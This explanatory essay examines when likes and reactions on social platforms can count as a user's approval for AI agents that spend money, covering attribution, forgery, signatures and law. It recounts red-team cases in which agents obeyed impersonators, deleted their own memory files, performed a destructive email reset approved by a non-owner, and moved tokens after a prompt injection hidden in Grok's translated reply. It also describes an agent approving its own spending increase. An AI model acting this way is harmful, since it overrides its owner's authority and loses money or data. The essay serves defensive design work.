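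In the last case, a user has set a tipping app to pay the author of any post she reposts. She reposts a promotion for a dubious investment with the comment "please don't fall for this". Under the rule she chose, the author gets a tip, though anyone who read her comment would know she didn't want to pay him. A simple if-then rule can't interpret the comment, but an agent built on a language model can, so its developer has a much weaker excuse for ignoring it. If she had reposted without a comment and trusted her followers to see the point, the agent could not have detected her disapproval, and the tip would have been within its authority. If the set-up page warned her that reposting a post to criticize it could still trigger a tip, she could avoid both results by choosing likes as her only trigger.

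### What an unlike can undo

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A like seems to meet this requirement, because the same tap that gives it can remove it. But the agent may already have sent a payment by then. Once a blockchain payment is final, the sender generally can't reverse it and has to rely on the recipient to return the money.

Withdrawal usually works only for the future. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make a company's earlier use of the data unlawful. In contract law, a person can't normally cancel a binding agreement just by taking back their acceptance. Achter told the terminal on 17 November 2021, nearly eight months after sending his thumbs-up, that he didn't consider himself bound. Deleting the emoji that day would almost certainly have made no difference.

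If an agent held each payment for ten minutes and checked that the like was still there before sending it, a user could cancel an accidental payment by removing the like in that time. The delay would hardly matter for tips, but it would be less welcome for token purchases, because the price could move in the meantime and some users choose these products for their speed.

After a purchase, she can try to sell the token, but that is a new trade and may well lose money. If she spends $5, pays a 1% fee and the token then loses a fifth of its value, she has $3.96 left before any selling costs. An agent can safely treat an unlike as a reason to stop a pending purchase, but it shouldn't treat one as an order to sell. That would repeat the original mistake of reading too much into a reaction, since people also remove likes to tidy their profiles or because they have fallen out with somebody.

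Removing one like also leaves the standing grant in place, so her next like will trigger another $5 payment. To end the grant, she may have to find the website again and disconnect her account, or move the money out of the wallet. A user who has forgotten that she enrolled might not know where to start. A developer could let her end the grant by replying "stop" to the agent, which would be about as easy as liking a post.

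She also has to know that the agent bought something. Desai and Riedl want AI agents to explain their actions so that users can better correct or prevent them. A short message would be enough if it said which post she liked, what the agent bought and how to turn it off. If the agent sent it before paying, she would still have time to object.

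## Whose approval it is: people, accounts and relayed messages

A like can count as a user's consent only if she gave it. Platforms record which account a like came from, and agents generally assume that the account's owner gave it. That is usually right, but a child can use an unlocked tablet to like a post, several employees can share one login, and a program can act from its owner's account while she is asleep.

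### The links between a person and an agent

Suppose Maria has an agent that buys $5 of a token whenever she likes one of the agent's posts. Attributing a like to Maria means crediting it to her rather than to her account or a program that uses the account. The agent receives only an event at the end of a chain that runs from her finger through a device, a logged-in session and an account.

The device proves that somebody touched the screen. If it has a lock, somebody also unlocked it with the owner's code or fingerprint, but that may have been an hour before the like, and her son may have borrowed the device since.

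The session is the time an app stays logged in. It proves that somebody once entered the right password or passed a similar check, but phone sessions can last for months, so the check may be old. Maria can also let other programs use her account, and the platform may record their likes the same way as hers.

The account identifier is normally a long number that the platform assigns and doesn't change. It is the best thing for an agent to match because it proves that a like came from the same account as earlier ones. It can't show which colleague liked a post from a shared company account, or whether the account has been stolen.

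A display name is text that the account's owner types in. On the chat service Discord, anyone can change theirs to match somebody else's, so the name doesn't prove who is writing. A handle such as @maria is slightly better evidence because only one account can hold it at a time, but if its owner gives it up, a stranger may be able to take it.

Even the account number doesn't show that Maria was present. A like at 3 a.m. could equally have come from Maria, her son using the tablet, or a scheduling program running on her behalf. This uncertainty hardly matters for an 8-cent tip, but it matters a good deal if the like releases her savings.

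The last step is for the agent to identify the sender. Ordinary software can easily compare an account number with a stored one. But an agent built on a language model often receives a conversation as text, and unless its developer has told it which account number to expect, the name at the top of a message may be its best clue to who sent it.

### Agents of Chaos: six agents and twenty researchers

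In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested what happens when agents have to work out for themselves who is talking to them. They set up six agents with OpenClaw and gave each one its own virtual machine, email access and a place on a Discord server. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break the agents.

Four of the agents, including one named Ash, ran on the language model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to Chris. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to Andy. Each agent's owner had administrative control over it. Everyone else counted as a non-owner but could still talk to it.

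In Case 8, a non-owner changed their Discord display name to "Chris". In the channel where the two had been talking, Ash noticed that the account number had not changed and refused to cooperate. The non-owner then opened a new private channel, still under the name "Chris". There, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and took the name and the tone of the messages as proof of identity. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, accepted a new name, and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

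Discord account numbers stay constant across channels, so Ash could in principle still have identified the impostor by account number, but it had nothing to compare the number with. Shapira and her co-authors suggest writing the owner's account number into the agent's permanent instructions. This would partly fix the problem on Discord, but they point out that it is harder to do for agents that work across several platforms.

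The instructions are also an insecure place to keep the number, because these agents could edit their own instruction files. Persuading the agent would be less likely to defeat a check that runs outside the language model, in software the agent can't rewrite. OpenClaw's list of approvers, which sets whose tick counts under a request, is a better option, provided the agent can't edit the list.

A researcher later used the same kind of impersonation to tell Ash about an invented emergency involving a named person, and Ash emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list. An agent that mistakes who sent a message can therefore harm people unconnected to it, as well as its owner.

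### Asking the wrong person to confirm

Case 1 shows that asking for confirmation doesn't help if the agent asks the wrong person. A non-owner named Natalie gave Ash a made-up password to keep secret, then later asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When she kept pushing, it proposed a "nuclear" option of resetting its whole email setup. Natalie approved. Ash asked again, she approved again, and it went ahead.

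The reset cut Ash off from its own mail, and Chris had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The reset didn't even delete the secret, since Chris could still see the email on the provider's website.

The mail setup belonged to Chris, but nobody asked him. Natalie gave the approval instead, and it met most of the conditions for a good signal, because Ash had described the action and she answered that question directly, then confirmed her answer. Her confirmation showed only that she meant her first answer. An agent that asks "are you sure?" before a risky step may look careful without checking whether the person answering has the right to decide.

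In Case 15, the agents Doug and Mira asked their owner, Andy, for confirmation, but through an account that might no longer have been his. A researcher named Gabriele had emailed them, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. The agents rightly refused to believe him. But they checked on Discord, where Andy's account replied, "I am still me, your creator", and both treated the reply as proof.

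If somebody had stolen the account, the thief would have said the same. Doug and Mira were also reassured by reaching the same conclusion, but both had relied on the same account. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a thief controls it. The risk is still 2% when two agents ask it. If they had used two channels with independent 2% risks, the chance of a thief controlling both would have been 0.04%.

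Doug had good reason to reject Gabriele's offer of other proof, because Gabriele would have controlled that proof himself. But the same rule would shut out a real owner who had lost his account. That owner would need a way back in that he had arranged beforehand and that a thief couldn't reach through Discord.

### How far the study's results go

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one successful attempt, and did not try to estimate how often they do. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before somebody found a way that worked, and the team didn't document every failed attempt. In another case, an agent rejected more than 14 variations on fake tags meant to signal special authority.

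The setup also made damage easier, because the agents had unrestricted access to the command line and the team did not follow OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to the channels an agent reads. Someone who runs OpenClaw as intended, as the only person who can message it, faces less risk from impostors than Chris did.

An agent that acts on public likes and replies can't follow that advice as easily, because strangers can write on the platform it reads. In this respect, Chris's Discord server is probably a closer model for such agents than a private chat with one owner.

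### Grok's public reply and Bankr's transfer

In early May 2026, a service called Bankr moved about $170,000 in cryptocurrency because of a reply that the chatbot Grok had posted on X. Bankr lets people trade by addressing posts to its bot. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly from its own X account.

Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes the team's rule that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". A stranger asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code, and Grok posted the translation as a public reply, which contained an instruction to Bankr's bot. Bankr treated the reply as an order from the wallet's holder and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the stranger, who quickly sold them.

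Estimates of the value vary with the price used. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives $150,000 to $200,000, and the news aggregator TodayOnChain gives about $174,000.

Unlike the agent in Case 8, which credited a message to the wrong account, Bankr correctly identified the reply as coming from Grok's account. Checking the account number would therefore not have helped. Under Bankr's rule, the account's posts counted as the wishes of whoever controlled it. But Grok writes much of what it posts at the request of strangers, so its replies are poor evidence of what anybody at xAI wants.

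*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it, and this works because the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. Grok, for example, couldn't move the tokens itself, but Bankr could.

Accounts differ on how the wallet got permission for such a large transfer. Bankr gives extra powers to wallets that hold a membership token. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the attacker reportedly sent that token to Grok's wallet before making the request, and Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* gives the same account. But the Russian news site The Insider, citing CryptoSlate, reports in *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* that the attacker found the token already in the wallet.

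The right fix depends on how the token got into the wallet. If the attacker sent it, then a stranger could expand a wallet's powers by sending it a token, and Bankr should require the holder to accept any new power. If the token was already there, somebody had left a powerful permission in place on a wallet that no person was watching, and a regular review of old permissions might have caught it.

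### What Bankr recovered and changed

Bankr's developer, 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds had come back and that the team would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. That 20% was worth an estimated $30,000 to $40,000, and some reports describe it as an informal reward for finding the flaw. According to TodayOnChain, a group called the DRB Task Force disputes Bankr's account and says the offer to return money came only after community members had obtained the attacker's personal details.

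Bankr had faced a similar problem in March 2025, when a user prompted Grok to hand over about 4 ETH, another cryptocurrency, in trading fees that the wallet had earned. Bankr then announced that it would stop responding to Grok, Bankless reported at the time. 0xDeployer said Bankr later rewrote its agent from scratch and lost the block in the process. A block is easy to lose in a rewrite if it exists only as a special case in the old code. Bankr would have found the gap before release if an automatic test had sent the bot a dummy order from Grok's account and checked that nothing happened.

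After the transfer, Bankr restored a stricter block on Grok. That protects this one wallet, but not the wallets of other accounts whose posts are written by a language model. Bankr also lets owners turn off commands in X replies, which is a broader fix because a public reply then no longer counts as an order, whoever writes it.

The other options are lists of permitted internet addresses and access keys with limited permissions. They should help owners who connect their own software to Bankr by making a stolen key less useful. They address a different weakness from the one in May, when the order arrived through X.

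A later breach of 14 Bankr wallets is a separate matter. Its cause is in dispute, so it isn't good evidence about misread replies.

### When somebody else reports the approval

A relayed approval is a report from another person or agent that the user has approved something, such as "Maria says it's fine to buy the tickets." The report may be true, but it is only evidence that the user approved, and the agent that receives it depends on the honesty and accuracy of whoever passed it on.

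People often imply that they have someone's approval without saying so. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher introduced himself to an agent by mentioning its owner's name and said that his whole team would be emailing the agent for a project. He did not have the owner's permission. The agent gave him emails that contained a social security number and a bank account number, both invented for the test.

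Attackers can also disguise themselves as trusted agents when the systems that agents use to talk to each other lack strong authentication, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025). Proving who sent a message solves only part of the problem, because an honest agent can still misunderstand Maria or pass on something it picked up from a web page.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document on how its language model should behave, distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone and everything else in a conversation. Under it, Claude should treat instructions that appear in emails, documents or search results "as information rather than as commands", and need not follow instructions from agents that aren't its principals. So if such an agent reports that Maria approved something, the report shouldn't authorise any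 action by itself, but it is a reason to look for her actual approval.

When one copy of Claude directs others, however, the copy in charge counts as a principal for its subagents (the helpers that carry out parts of the task), so they can treat its messages as instructions. The results they send back count only as information. This is practical because a subagent may have no contact with the user. But if the copy in charge wrongly concludes that Maria has approved a purchase, a subagent that trusts it may make the purchase.

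*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes a way to narrow that gap. The method looks at the whole path that a request takes through a series of agents and gives each one a value h, which is 1 if the action needs human approval there and 0 if it doesn't. The value for the path is

h(path) = h₁ OR h₂ OR … OR hₙ

so a single 1 anywhere makes the result 1. Suppose Maria's assistant asks a travel agent program, which asks a payment program, and only the payment program requires approval. The values are 0, 0 and 1, so the whole path needs approval, and the software won't proceed until it has evidence of one. No agent can avoid the requirement by handing the job to another.

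The proof is short and convincing, but it guarantees only that evidence of approval is present. If the payment program accepts the assistant's statement that "Maria said yes" as evidence, the rule can be satisfied without anyone asking Maria. The method therefore needs to define evidence strictly, for example as a record that the payment program can look up itself.

### The cost of checking

Agents shouldn't distrust every relayed approval. Secretaries regularly pass on their employers' decisions, and most offices couldn't function if nobody believed them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, makes the related point that asking users to clarify unclear instructions can burden them and reduce the value of having an agent. Anthropic's constitution also treats checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault.

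An agent can confirm relayed approvals less often if it first checks whether the messenger could have approved the action on her own. If a company lets its office manager spend up to $500, an agent can buy a $200 chair on her approval, whether or not she reported the director's view correctly. If she says that the director has approved a $20,000 purchase, the agent needs to verify the director's approval.

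The assistant can also send a link to Maria's reaction along with its message. The receiving agent can then check on the platform which account reacted, to which message and when. The agent no longer has to trust the assistant's report, but the approval still has all the usual weaknesses of an account's reaction.

Relayed refusals need less checking than relayed approvals. Under the constitution, Claude should be wary of unverified text that claims to come from the business that deployed it and tries to unlock something, but less wary if the text asks for more caution. The same reasoning applies here, because an agent that wrongly believes Maria has agreed may lose her money that she can't get back, while one that wrongly believes she has changed her mind usually loses her only some time. A false "stop" can still do harm, for instance by delaying a rent payment, so an agent that stops because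 of a relayed message should tell her promptly.

### When the agent presses the button

Some AI agents operate a web browser for their users, reading pages, filling in forms and clicking, often while logged in as the user. If Maria's agent likes a post or presses "approve", the website may record that the action came from her account, her session and possibly her own computer. All of these details can be correct even though Maria did not take the action herself.

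If Maria tells her agent to buy a train ticket for less than $80, she has authorised it to press the railway's "buy" button, just as she might authorise a human assistant. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines the permission such an agent needs. The user should be able to revoke it, it should cover only what she has authorised within her existing account rights, and the account holder should remain the party to the contract, with the agent acting as her representative.

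It's different when the button is supposed to control the agent. Suppose the cheapest ticket costs $300, and the payment service asks Maria to confirm that her agent may go over its limit. If the agent sees that question in her browser and presses "yes", it has approved its own request. The record will show that the correct account answered a clear question, but Maria didn't make the decision. The agent doesn't have to be malicious to do this, since it may treat a confirmation box as one more obstacle to finishing the task.

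Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. Security researchers have repeatedly shown that instructions planted in web pages can steer browser agents into actions their users didn't ask for. An approval meant to restrain the agent therefore has to come through something the agent can't operate, such as a prompt on a separate device. Giving the agent its own account would also help, because its clicks would then carry a different number from Maria's.

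Websites could tell whether a person or her agent clicked if agents identified themselves. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a scheme that would let a website or another agent verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person that agent acts for, and whether she has permitted the action. A payment service could then accept the agent's click on "buy" and reject its click on "let my agent spend more".

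When Bankr's bot read Grok's reply, it could identify the account but had no such verifiable statement of who had authorised Grok to spend money, or how much. The scheme would still depend on how securely it identifies Maria. It allows for a link to an email account, which is convenient, but a thief who controlled her email might be able to create permissions in her name.

### Whose act it is in law

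Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone can prove this with any kind of evidence, including evidence that a security procedure was effective in identifying that person. The context, including any agreement between the parties, determines what the record commits the person to.

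The law therefore attributes a message to the person who sent it, whatever name it carries. If a stranger adopts Maria's display name and orders something, the order isn't her act. If her son likes a post on her tablet, the like isn't her act either, even though the account number is correct, and a seller would need some other reason to hold her to it. The account number is still useful evidence, because the account's owner is usually the one who used it, and Maria may have trouble convincing a court that this time she didn't.

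A person can also act through a program. The law's drafters give the example of a computer that its owner has programmed to order goods when stock information meets certain conditions. The order counts as the owner's, even though nobody looked at it before it went out. Similarly, if Maria set up her token-buying agent and it bought the right token for $5 after she liked the right post, the purchase is almost certainly hers.

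It is harder to say whose act it is when a stranger talks Maria's agent into something. A seller who didn't know about the trick can argue that Maria chose to use the agent and should bear the risk that it misbehaves. Maria can argue that the stranger was the one acting and used her agent as a tool, as a thief might use her car. The drafters' example of a stock-ordering computer doesn't settle this, because a passer-by couldn't persuade that computer to order a thousand extra chairs.

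Under agency law, a principal can also be bound by someone with apparent authority, which exists when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that this person acts for her. An impostor who copies Chris's display name has no apparent authority, because Chris did nothing to create that impression. Grok's replies probably had none either, because Bankr created the wallet automatically and itself chose to treat the account's posts as orders.

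However, these rules may not apply directly to software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent is not an agent in law, so the rule on when a human agent may appoint a subagent doesn't govern an AI agent that creates another. It argues that the reason for the rule may apply even more strongly to software, which can create helpers faster than any principal could review them. It proposes a legal document, written beforehand, that sets out whether the agent may delegate and how far.

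*Law at the Speed of AI* also considers an employee's approval in Slack, such as a tick. The approval can immediately change what an AI agent has access to, but its legal effect is uncertain at the time, and it is weaker evidence than approval through a formal legal document. The company may need that evidence months later, if the employee says that a colleague was using her computer or that her own assistant program posted the tick.

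Who finally bears a loss will often depend on contracts. Terms of service commonly make account holders responsible for what happens under their accounts, so a platform might be able to hold Maria responsible for her son's like. A seller who isn't a party to those terms may not be able to rely on them. Maria's agreement with the company that supplies her agent may decide which of them bears the loss, though consumer law can limit how much of the risk the company can pass on to her.

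The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives some protection to individuals who make mistakes when dealing with someone else's automated system. If Maria herself likes the wrong post and the seller's software gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she may be able to undo the purchase. She has to tell the seller promptly and either return what she received or follow reasonable instructions for dealing with it. She also must not have benefited from it, so she couldn't undo the purchase of a token she had already sold at a profit.

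## How approval signals are forged and what platform records prove

An agent can act on a forged like even if it matches the right account number. For a like to be genuine, the user must have tapped the heart herself after seeing what she was liking, the notification sent to the agent must report a like that actually happened, and the post must still read as it did when she liked it. A forger needs to break only one of these conditions, and each requires a different defence.

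### Likes the user never gave

A thief who steals Maria's logged-in session can like posts as her until the session ends. He doesn't need her password, and the platform will record her account number. With her permission, an app can also like posts on her behalf, using a function described in X's *Likes*. The app holds an access token, a long code that the platform accepts in place of a password, and anyone who copies the token can use it too.

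*Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) describes how the security company Wiz found it could reach about 1.5 million tokens in an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and vote. Anyone with a token could have acted as the agent it belonged to. Moltbook has since fixed the flaw, but until then an agent's vote was poor evidence of what the agent had done, let alone what its owner wanted.

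A valid session or token doesn't prove that the user was present, because someone may have stolen it. She can reduce the risk of theft by closing old sessions and removing apps she no longer uses, and platforms can issue tokens that expire quickly. Before an expensive action, the agent can ask her to unlock her device again, which should stop a thief who has only her session.

An agent that acts on likes needs to read them but not to add them. If it can do both, it could end up approving its own proposal, so its developer should request only permission to read.

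Platform limits on the number of likes are too loose to do much to limit spending through a stolen token. According to a 2025 version of its documentation, X allowed an app to send 50 likes per user in 15 minutes and 1,000 in a day. If an agent spends $5 per like, someone with a stolen token could trigger $250 of purchases in the first 15 minutes and $5,000 in a day. A $50 daily cap set by the user would stop the purchases after ten likes.

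X bans automated likes without exception, so an app should presumably send a like only when a person has asked it to. The ban gives X a reason to suspend offenders, but it doesn't help an agent detect automated likes. X's sample notices list five fields for a like: an ID for the like, the post, the post's author and two times. None identifies the app or device, so a like that Maria taps herself looks the same as one sent by a script.

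### Likejacking and other disguises

Likejacking means tricking a person into pressing a like button she can't see or doesn't recognise. A web page might show a video with a "play" button and place a real, invisible like button on top of it. The trick became common on Facebook in the early 2010s. The person is logged in and does click, so every detail in the platform's record is correct, but she never saw what she was agreeing to.

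Websites' standard defence against hidden buttons is to tell browsers not to display their pages inside other sites. That defence doesn't work for a like button made for embedding, because the button is supposed to appear on other sites. The platform can instead open its own window and ask for a second click before counting the like.

Likejacking used to be mostly a nuisance that put unwanted links in front of a person's friends. If her likes also trigger purchases, a hidden button can cost her money. An agent can't detect likejacking from the record, so its developer has to choose a signal that is harder to trick someone into giving. Oracle's "aligned" comment is better than a heart because a hidden button can capture a click much more easily than a typed word.

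A post can also mislead people without hiding a button. Feeds often cut long posts short, so a user may like a post after seeing only two lines, while her agent reads all twenty. If the post doesn't mention until line fifteen that a like buys a token, only the agent has read that term. Putting the action and the amount in the first line would largely solve this.

AI agents are vulnerable to a version of the same trick, called prompt injection, in which someone writes text that a language model mistakes for instructions. According to Tran, an assessment of Moltbook's first 72 hours found 506 such attacks, including some that could get an agent to vote for posts. Such a vote does come from the agent's account, but the owner doesn't know about it.

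### Notices of likes that never happened

A forger may be able to fake a like without access to the user's account. An agent that receives likes by webhook has an address on the public internet, and anyone who learns that address can send it a fake like notification. The platform will have no record of the like because it never took place there.

The agent therefore needs proof of where the notice came from. X's *V2 Webhooks API* explains the usual method. X and the developer share a secret code. X uses the code and the full text of each notice to compute a signature, which it sends with the notice. The agent's software repeats the calculation and rejects the notice if its result doesn't match the signature. A forger who doesn't know the code can't compute the right signature, and changing even one character of a genuine notice makes its signature wrong.

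X also regularly sends a challenge to the webhook address, and the developer's software must answer correctly to keep receiving notices. This check proves to X that the developer controls the address, but not to the developer that later notices come from X. A developer who builds only this required check can therefore have a working product that accepts forged notices.

Slack offers a similar shared secret for connecting OpenClaw, but recommends Socket Mode. The software opens a connection to Slack's servers and receives events through it, so a stranger has no public address to send a false notice to.

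The agent can also ask the platform whether the like exists. On X, checking the list of people who liked a post works poorly for popular posts, because the list never includes more than 100 accounts. If 5,000 people liked the post, Maria may be among the 4,900 missing from the list. The agent can instead ask for the posts that Maria has liked.

Software can also misread a genuine notice. X uses the same event type for likes a user gives and likes her posts receive, and sends both unless the developer chooses a direction. If the developer is careless, the software could treat a stranger's like on Maria's post as a like from Maria, letting the stranger spend her money without stealing any credentials. Choosing "outbound", which covers only the likes she gives, avoids the problem.

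X may also deliver the same notice more than once, since it supports retries and lets developers request a replay of past events. An agent should store the ID of each like it has acted on, so that a repeated notice doesn't trigger a second payment.

### Posts that change after the like

Suppose a post reads "Like this to give 5 cents to the flood fund", and 800 people like it. The author then changes the text to "Like this to buy $5 of my token". If the likes stay on the edited post, an agent that reads it now could treat them as 800 orders for the token. The likes are real, but the agent can't tell from the current post which text each person saw when she liked it.

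Subscribers to X's premium service can edit a post up to five times, and the post keeps the likes that earlier versions received. X's *About Edit post*, a help page, gives the time limit as an hour, while *Edit Posts*, a page for developers, gives it as 30 minutes. The hour seems more likely to be current, because a sample notice from July 2026 shows a post that its author can edit for exactly an hour. An agent needn't rely on either page, since X can report when editing closes for each post.

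X also keeps the old versions. Each edit creates a new post ID, and X credits likes to the version that was visible when people gave them. The ID in a like notice should therefore lead to the text Maria saw if the software requests that exact version, since X returns the latest one by default.

According to *Edit published post API Reference* from Zernio, a company that sells posting software, a Discord message keeps the same ID after an edit, and there is no time limit on editing. A tick that someone gave on Monday can therefore appear under different words on Friday. An agent that treats reactions as approval should save the message's text when it receives the reaction.

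The danger is smaller when the agent wrote the request itself, because Discord doesn't let other members edit the agent's messages and the agent already knows which command it asked about.

Some networks tie a like to the exact content of a post by including a hash, a short code computed from that content. Changing even one letter produces a different hash. Bluesky's *Liking and reposting* explains that a like on the social network contains both the post's address and its hash. If the post's current hash doesn't match the one in the like, the user liked different content, and the agent should stop.

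Farcaster also identifies a liked post by its author and hash. Neynar's *Messages* lists a message type for adding a post and one for removing it, but none for editing it. To change the wording, an author has to publish a new post, which starts with no likes.

A hash protects only the data used to compute it. If a post links to a web page with the price and the fee, the page's owner can change both without changing the post's hash. Whether the hash protects pictures depends on the network. Bluesky stores pictures separately but puts their hashes in the post, so replacing one would be detectable. Farcaster posts contain the web addresses of embedded material, and the material at those addresses can change. Farcaster also allows users to react to a web address instead of a post, and a like of that kind isn't tied to any specific text.

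### What six platforms record

The table compares these records with those on Nostr, an open network where users sign their own messages and publish them through independent servers called relays.

| Platform | Who can read a like | Whose key signs it | Does it fix the exact text? | How removal appears | How software checks the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | The person who gave it, the post's author, and apps that either has authorised | No user's key | Partly: each edited version has its own ID | No notice, so software has to ask again | Signature made with a secret shared with X |
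| Bluesky | Anyone | The account's key, which signs all its records together | Yes, by hash | The record disappears | Checks the signature against the account's public key |
| Farcaster | Anyone | A key that the account has approved | Yes, by hash, unless the like is for a web address | A separate signed message | Checks the signature and that the account approved the key |
| Nostr | Anyone who can reach a relay that holds it | The user's key | Yes, by hash | A signed deletion request, which a relay may ignore | Checks the signature |
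| Slack | Members of the conversation, and apps with access | No user's key | No: an edited message keeps its identifier | A separate notice | Shared secret, or a connection that the software opens |
| Discord | People who can see the channel, and bots with access | No user's key | No: an edited message keeps its ID | A separate notice | A connection that the bot opens |

X made likes private in June 2024. The author of a post can still see who liked it, but other people can't (Fortune, 2024). X treats likes as private events and sends them to apps only with a user's permission. This protects users from strangers who might study which of their likes lead to purchases.

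A relayed approval is harder to check on X than on Bluesky or Farcaster. If an assistant reports that Maria liked a post on X, the receiving agent can't follow a link to confirm it unless Maria or the post's author has given it access. On Bluesky or Farcaster, the agent can look up the like itself. Bluesky's *app.bsky.feed.getLikes* request, for example, returns the likes for a particular post and hash.

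X's privacy rules let a developer collect less data. An app can ask X for the likes on one specific post and set a time when X will stop sending them. An agent that used both options would receive Maria's answer to its own request but not her like on a friend's holiday photo.

Removed likes are harder to detect on X, because its documented events include unfollowing, unmuting and unblocking but not unliking. An agent that holds a payment for ten minutes therefore has to check the like again before it pays. X does send a notice when a user withdraws an app's access, and an agent should treat that notice as the end of any standing grant.

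On Discord, a moderator with the right permission can remove other people's reactions, so a removal doesn't always come from the user. Stopping is still the safe response for the agent.

On Nostr, software also has to check the content of a reaction, because likes and dislikes are the same type of signed event. A plus sign means a like and a minus sign means a dislike. A program that only checked whether Maria had reacted could take her dislike as permission.

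### What a valid signature proves

Software signs a record with a private key, which its holder keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that a person or program used the private key on that exact data.

On Farcaster, each like carries its own signature. The receiving software hashes the like and compares the result with the hash in the message, checks the signature, and confirms that the account has approved the signing key. Removing a like through Neynar's *Delete reaction* also requires a signer that the user has approved.

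Bluesky's method is less direct. *AT Repo*, a draft technical standard (Holmgren and Newbold, 2026), describes how an account's posts, likes and other records are stored together in a repository. Software hashes each record and combines the hashes in a tree, so that the single hash at the top depends on every record. It then uses the account's key to sign a short statement containing the top hash. To check one like, software needs only the like, the part of the tree that connects it to the top, and the signed statement.

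Farcaster's signatures are better evidence than X's notices if the user and the agent's developer later disagree. X signs its notices with a secret it shares with the developer, so he could have forged a signed notice himself. The signature assures him that the notice came from X, but it doesn't prove that to Maria or a court. For a Farcaster like, he can show them a signed message that he couldn't have made without an approved key.

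A developer who wants to check a Bluesky like later has to keep a copy of it, because after someone removes a like, the current repository no longer shows that it existed. The developer should also save the account's public key with the copy, since accounts can change their keys.

Even then, the signature may not be evidence of anything Maria did. On networks of this kind, a server or an app often signs for the user. According to the notes of ATCR, an independent project built on Bluesky's protocol, the server that hosts an account signs new records with the account's key. Maria never handles the key, so a valid signature shows that her server accepted the like. If a thief takes over her session and likes a post, the server will sign that like too.

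If a user held her own signing key, she would not need to trust the server, but anyone who copied the key could sign as her from then on. Nostr users hold their own keys and face this risk.

A signature also doesn't prove when she gave the like. The time in a signed like usually comes from the software that created it, and that software could enter an earlier time. An agent whose request expires after 30 minutes should use the time it received the like to decide whether the like arrived before the deadline.

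Most importantly, a signature doesn't show intent. If Maria likes a post by accident, out of politeness or because of a hidden button, the signature is just as valid as if she had considered it carefully. Grok's Morse code reply would also have passed a signature check. Signatures prevent people from inventing or altering records, but the agent still has to find out what the user meant.

### Counting likes from the public

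Some agents might act on the number of likes a post receives, for example by buying a token once 1,000 people have liked it. The count measures popular support, but the people who liked the post don't own the money, and its owner still hasn't agreed to the purchase.

She could agree to such a rule in advance, making it a standing grant triggered by the count. But other people can change the count, and may be able to do so cheaply. X bans apps that sell likes, though a buyer needs only one seller who ignores the ban.

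Suppose that a forger needs N likes, that each costs q, and that the action is worth V to him. Forging them pays when

V > N × q

At an illustrative price of one cent each, a forger can buy 1,000 fake likes for $10. Requiring 1,000 likes therefore can't protect an action worth $500 to him, because he would still make $490. To remove his profit, the developer would have to require 50,000 likes, which hardly any honest post would receive. If the requirement stayed at 1,000, fake likes would have to cost at least 50 cents each.

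V is the forger's gain, which may be much less than the agent spends. If he is promoting a token and keeps a tenth of each purchase, a $500 purchase earns him $50, which is still five times the $10 he spent on likes. The gain also grows with the number of agents that follow the same count. If 200 users have each told an agent to spend $5 when a post reaches 1,000 likes, one $10 forgery triggers $1,000 in purchases, even though each user's spending cap limits her own loss.

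The forger may not need to buy all 1,000 likes. A post with 900 genuine likes needs only 100 more, which cost $1. He can also reuse fake accounts. If he buys 1,000 accounts at 50 cents each, the first forgery costs $500, but if he uses them on 100 posts, each like costs half a cent.

Platforms do remove fake likes, which lowers the forger's average gain. If only one forgery in ten lasts long enough to trigger the $500 action, that gain is $50 per attempt, still more than the $10 he pays. To make him break even, the platform would have to stop 98% of his attempts before the agent acted.

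Tran reports that Moltbook's 1.5 million agent accounts belonged to about 17,000 people, or some 88 accounts each. At that average, 1,000 votes could have come from just 12 people. Moltbook had unusually weak checks on who could register, so the ratio doesn't apply to X or Bluesky. But prompt injection could make votes even easier to get on any site where agents vote, because one planted message may collect votes from many agents with genuine owners.

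Signatures don't solve this problem, since 1,000 fake accounts can produce 1,000 valid signatures. It would help more to check the accounts and ignore, for example, any opened last week. On Bluesky and Farcaster, an agent can list the accounts and examine them. On X, it can see the total but only 100 of the names, so it can't check most of the accounts behind a large total.

Counting likes works much better when the voters are known beforehand. Suppose the 30 members of a club share a fund and agree that an agent may make a purchase when 16 of them like its proposal. The agent can check each like against a list of the members' account numbers and ignore likes from anyone else. Buying likes from strangers would achieve nothing, and a forger would have to deceive 16 members or take over their accounts.

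## Tying an approval to one exact action

Even a genuine like from the right account doesn't include an action, amount, recipient or deadline, so the agent's software has to take these from its settings. If someone raises Maria's default from $5 to $50 on Tuesday night, her likes on Wednesday will cost ten times as much, but their records will look the same as before.

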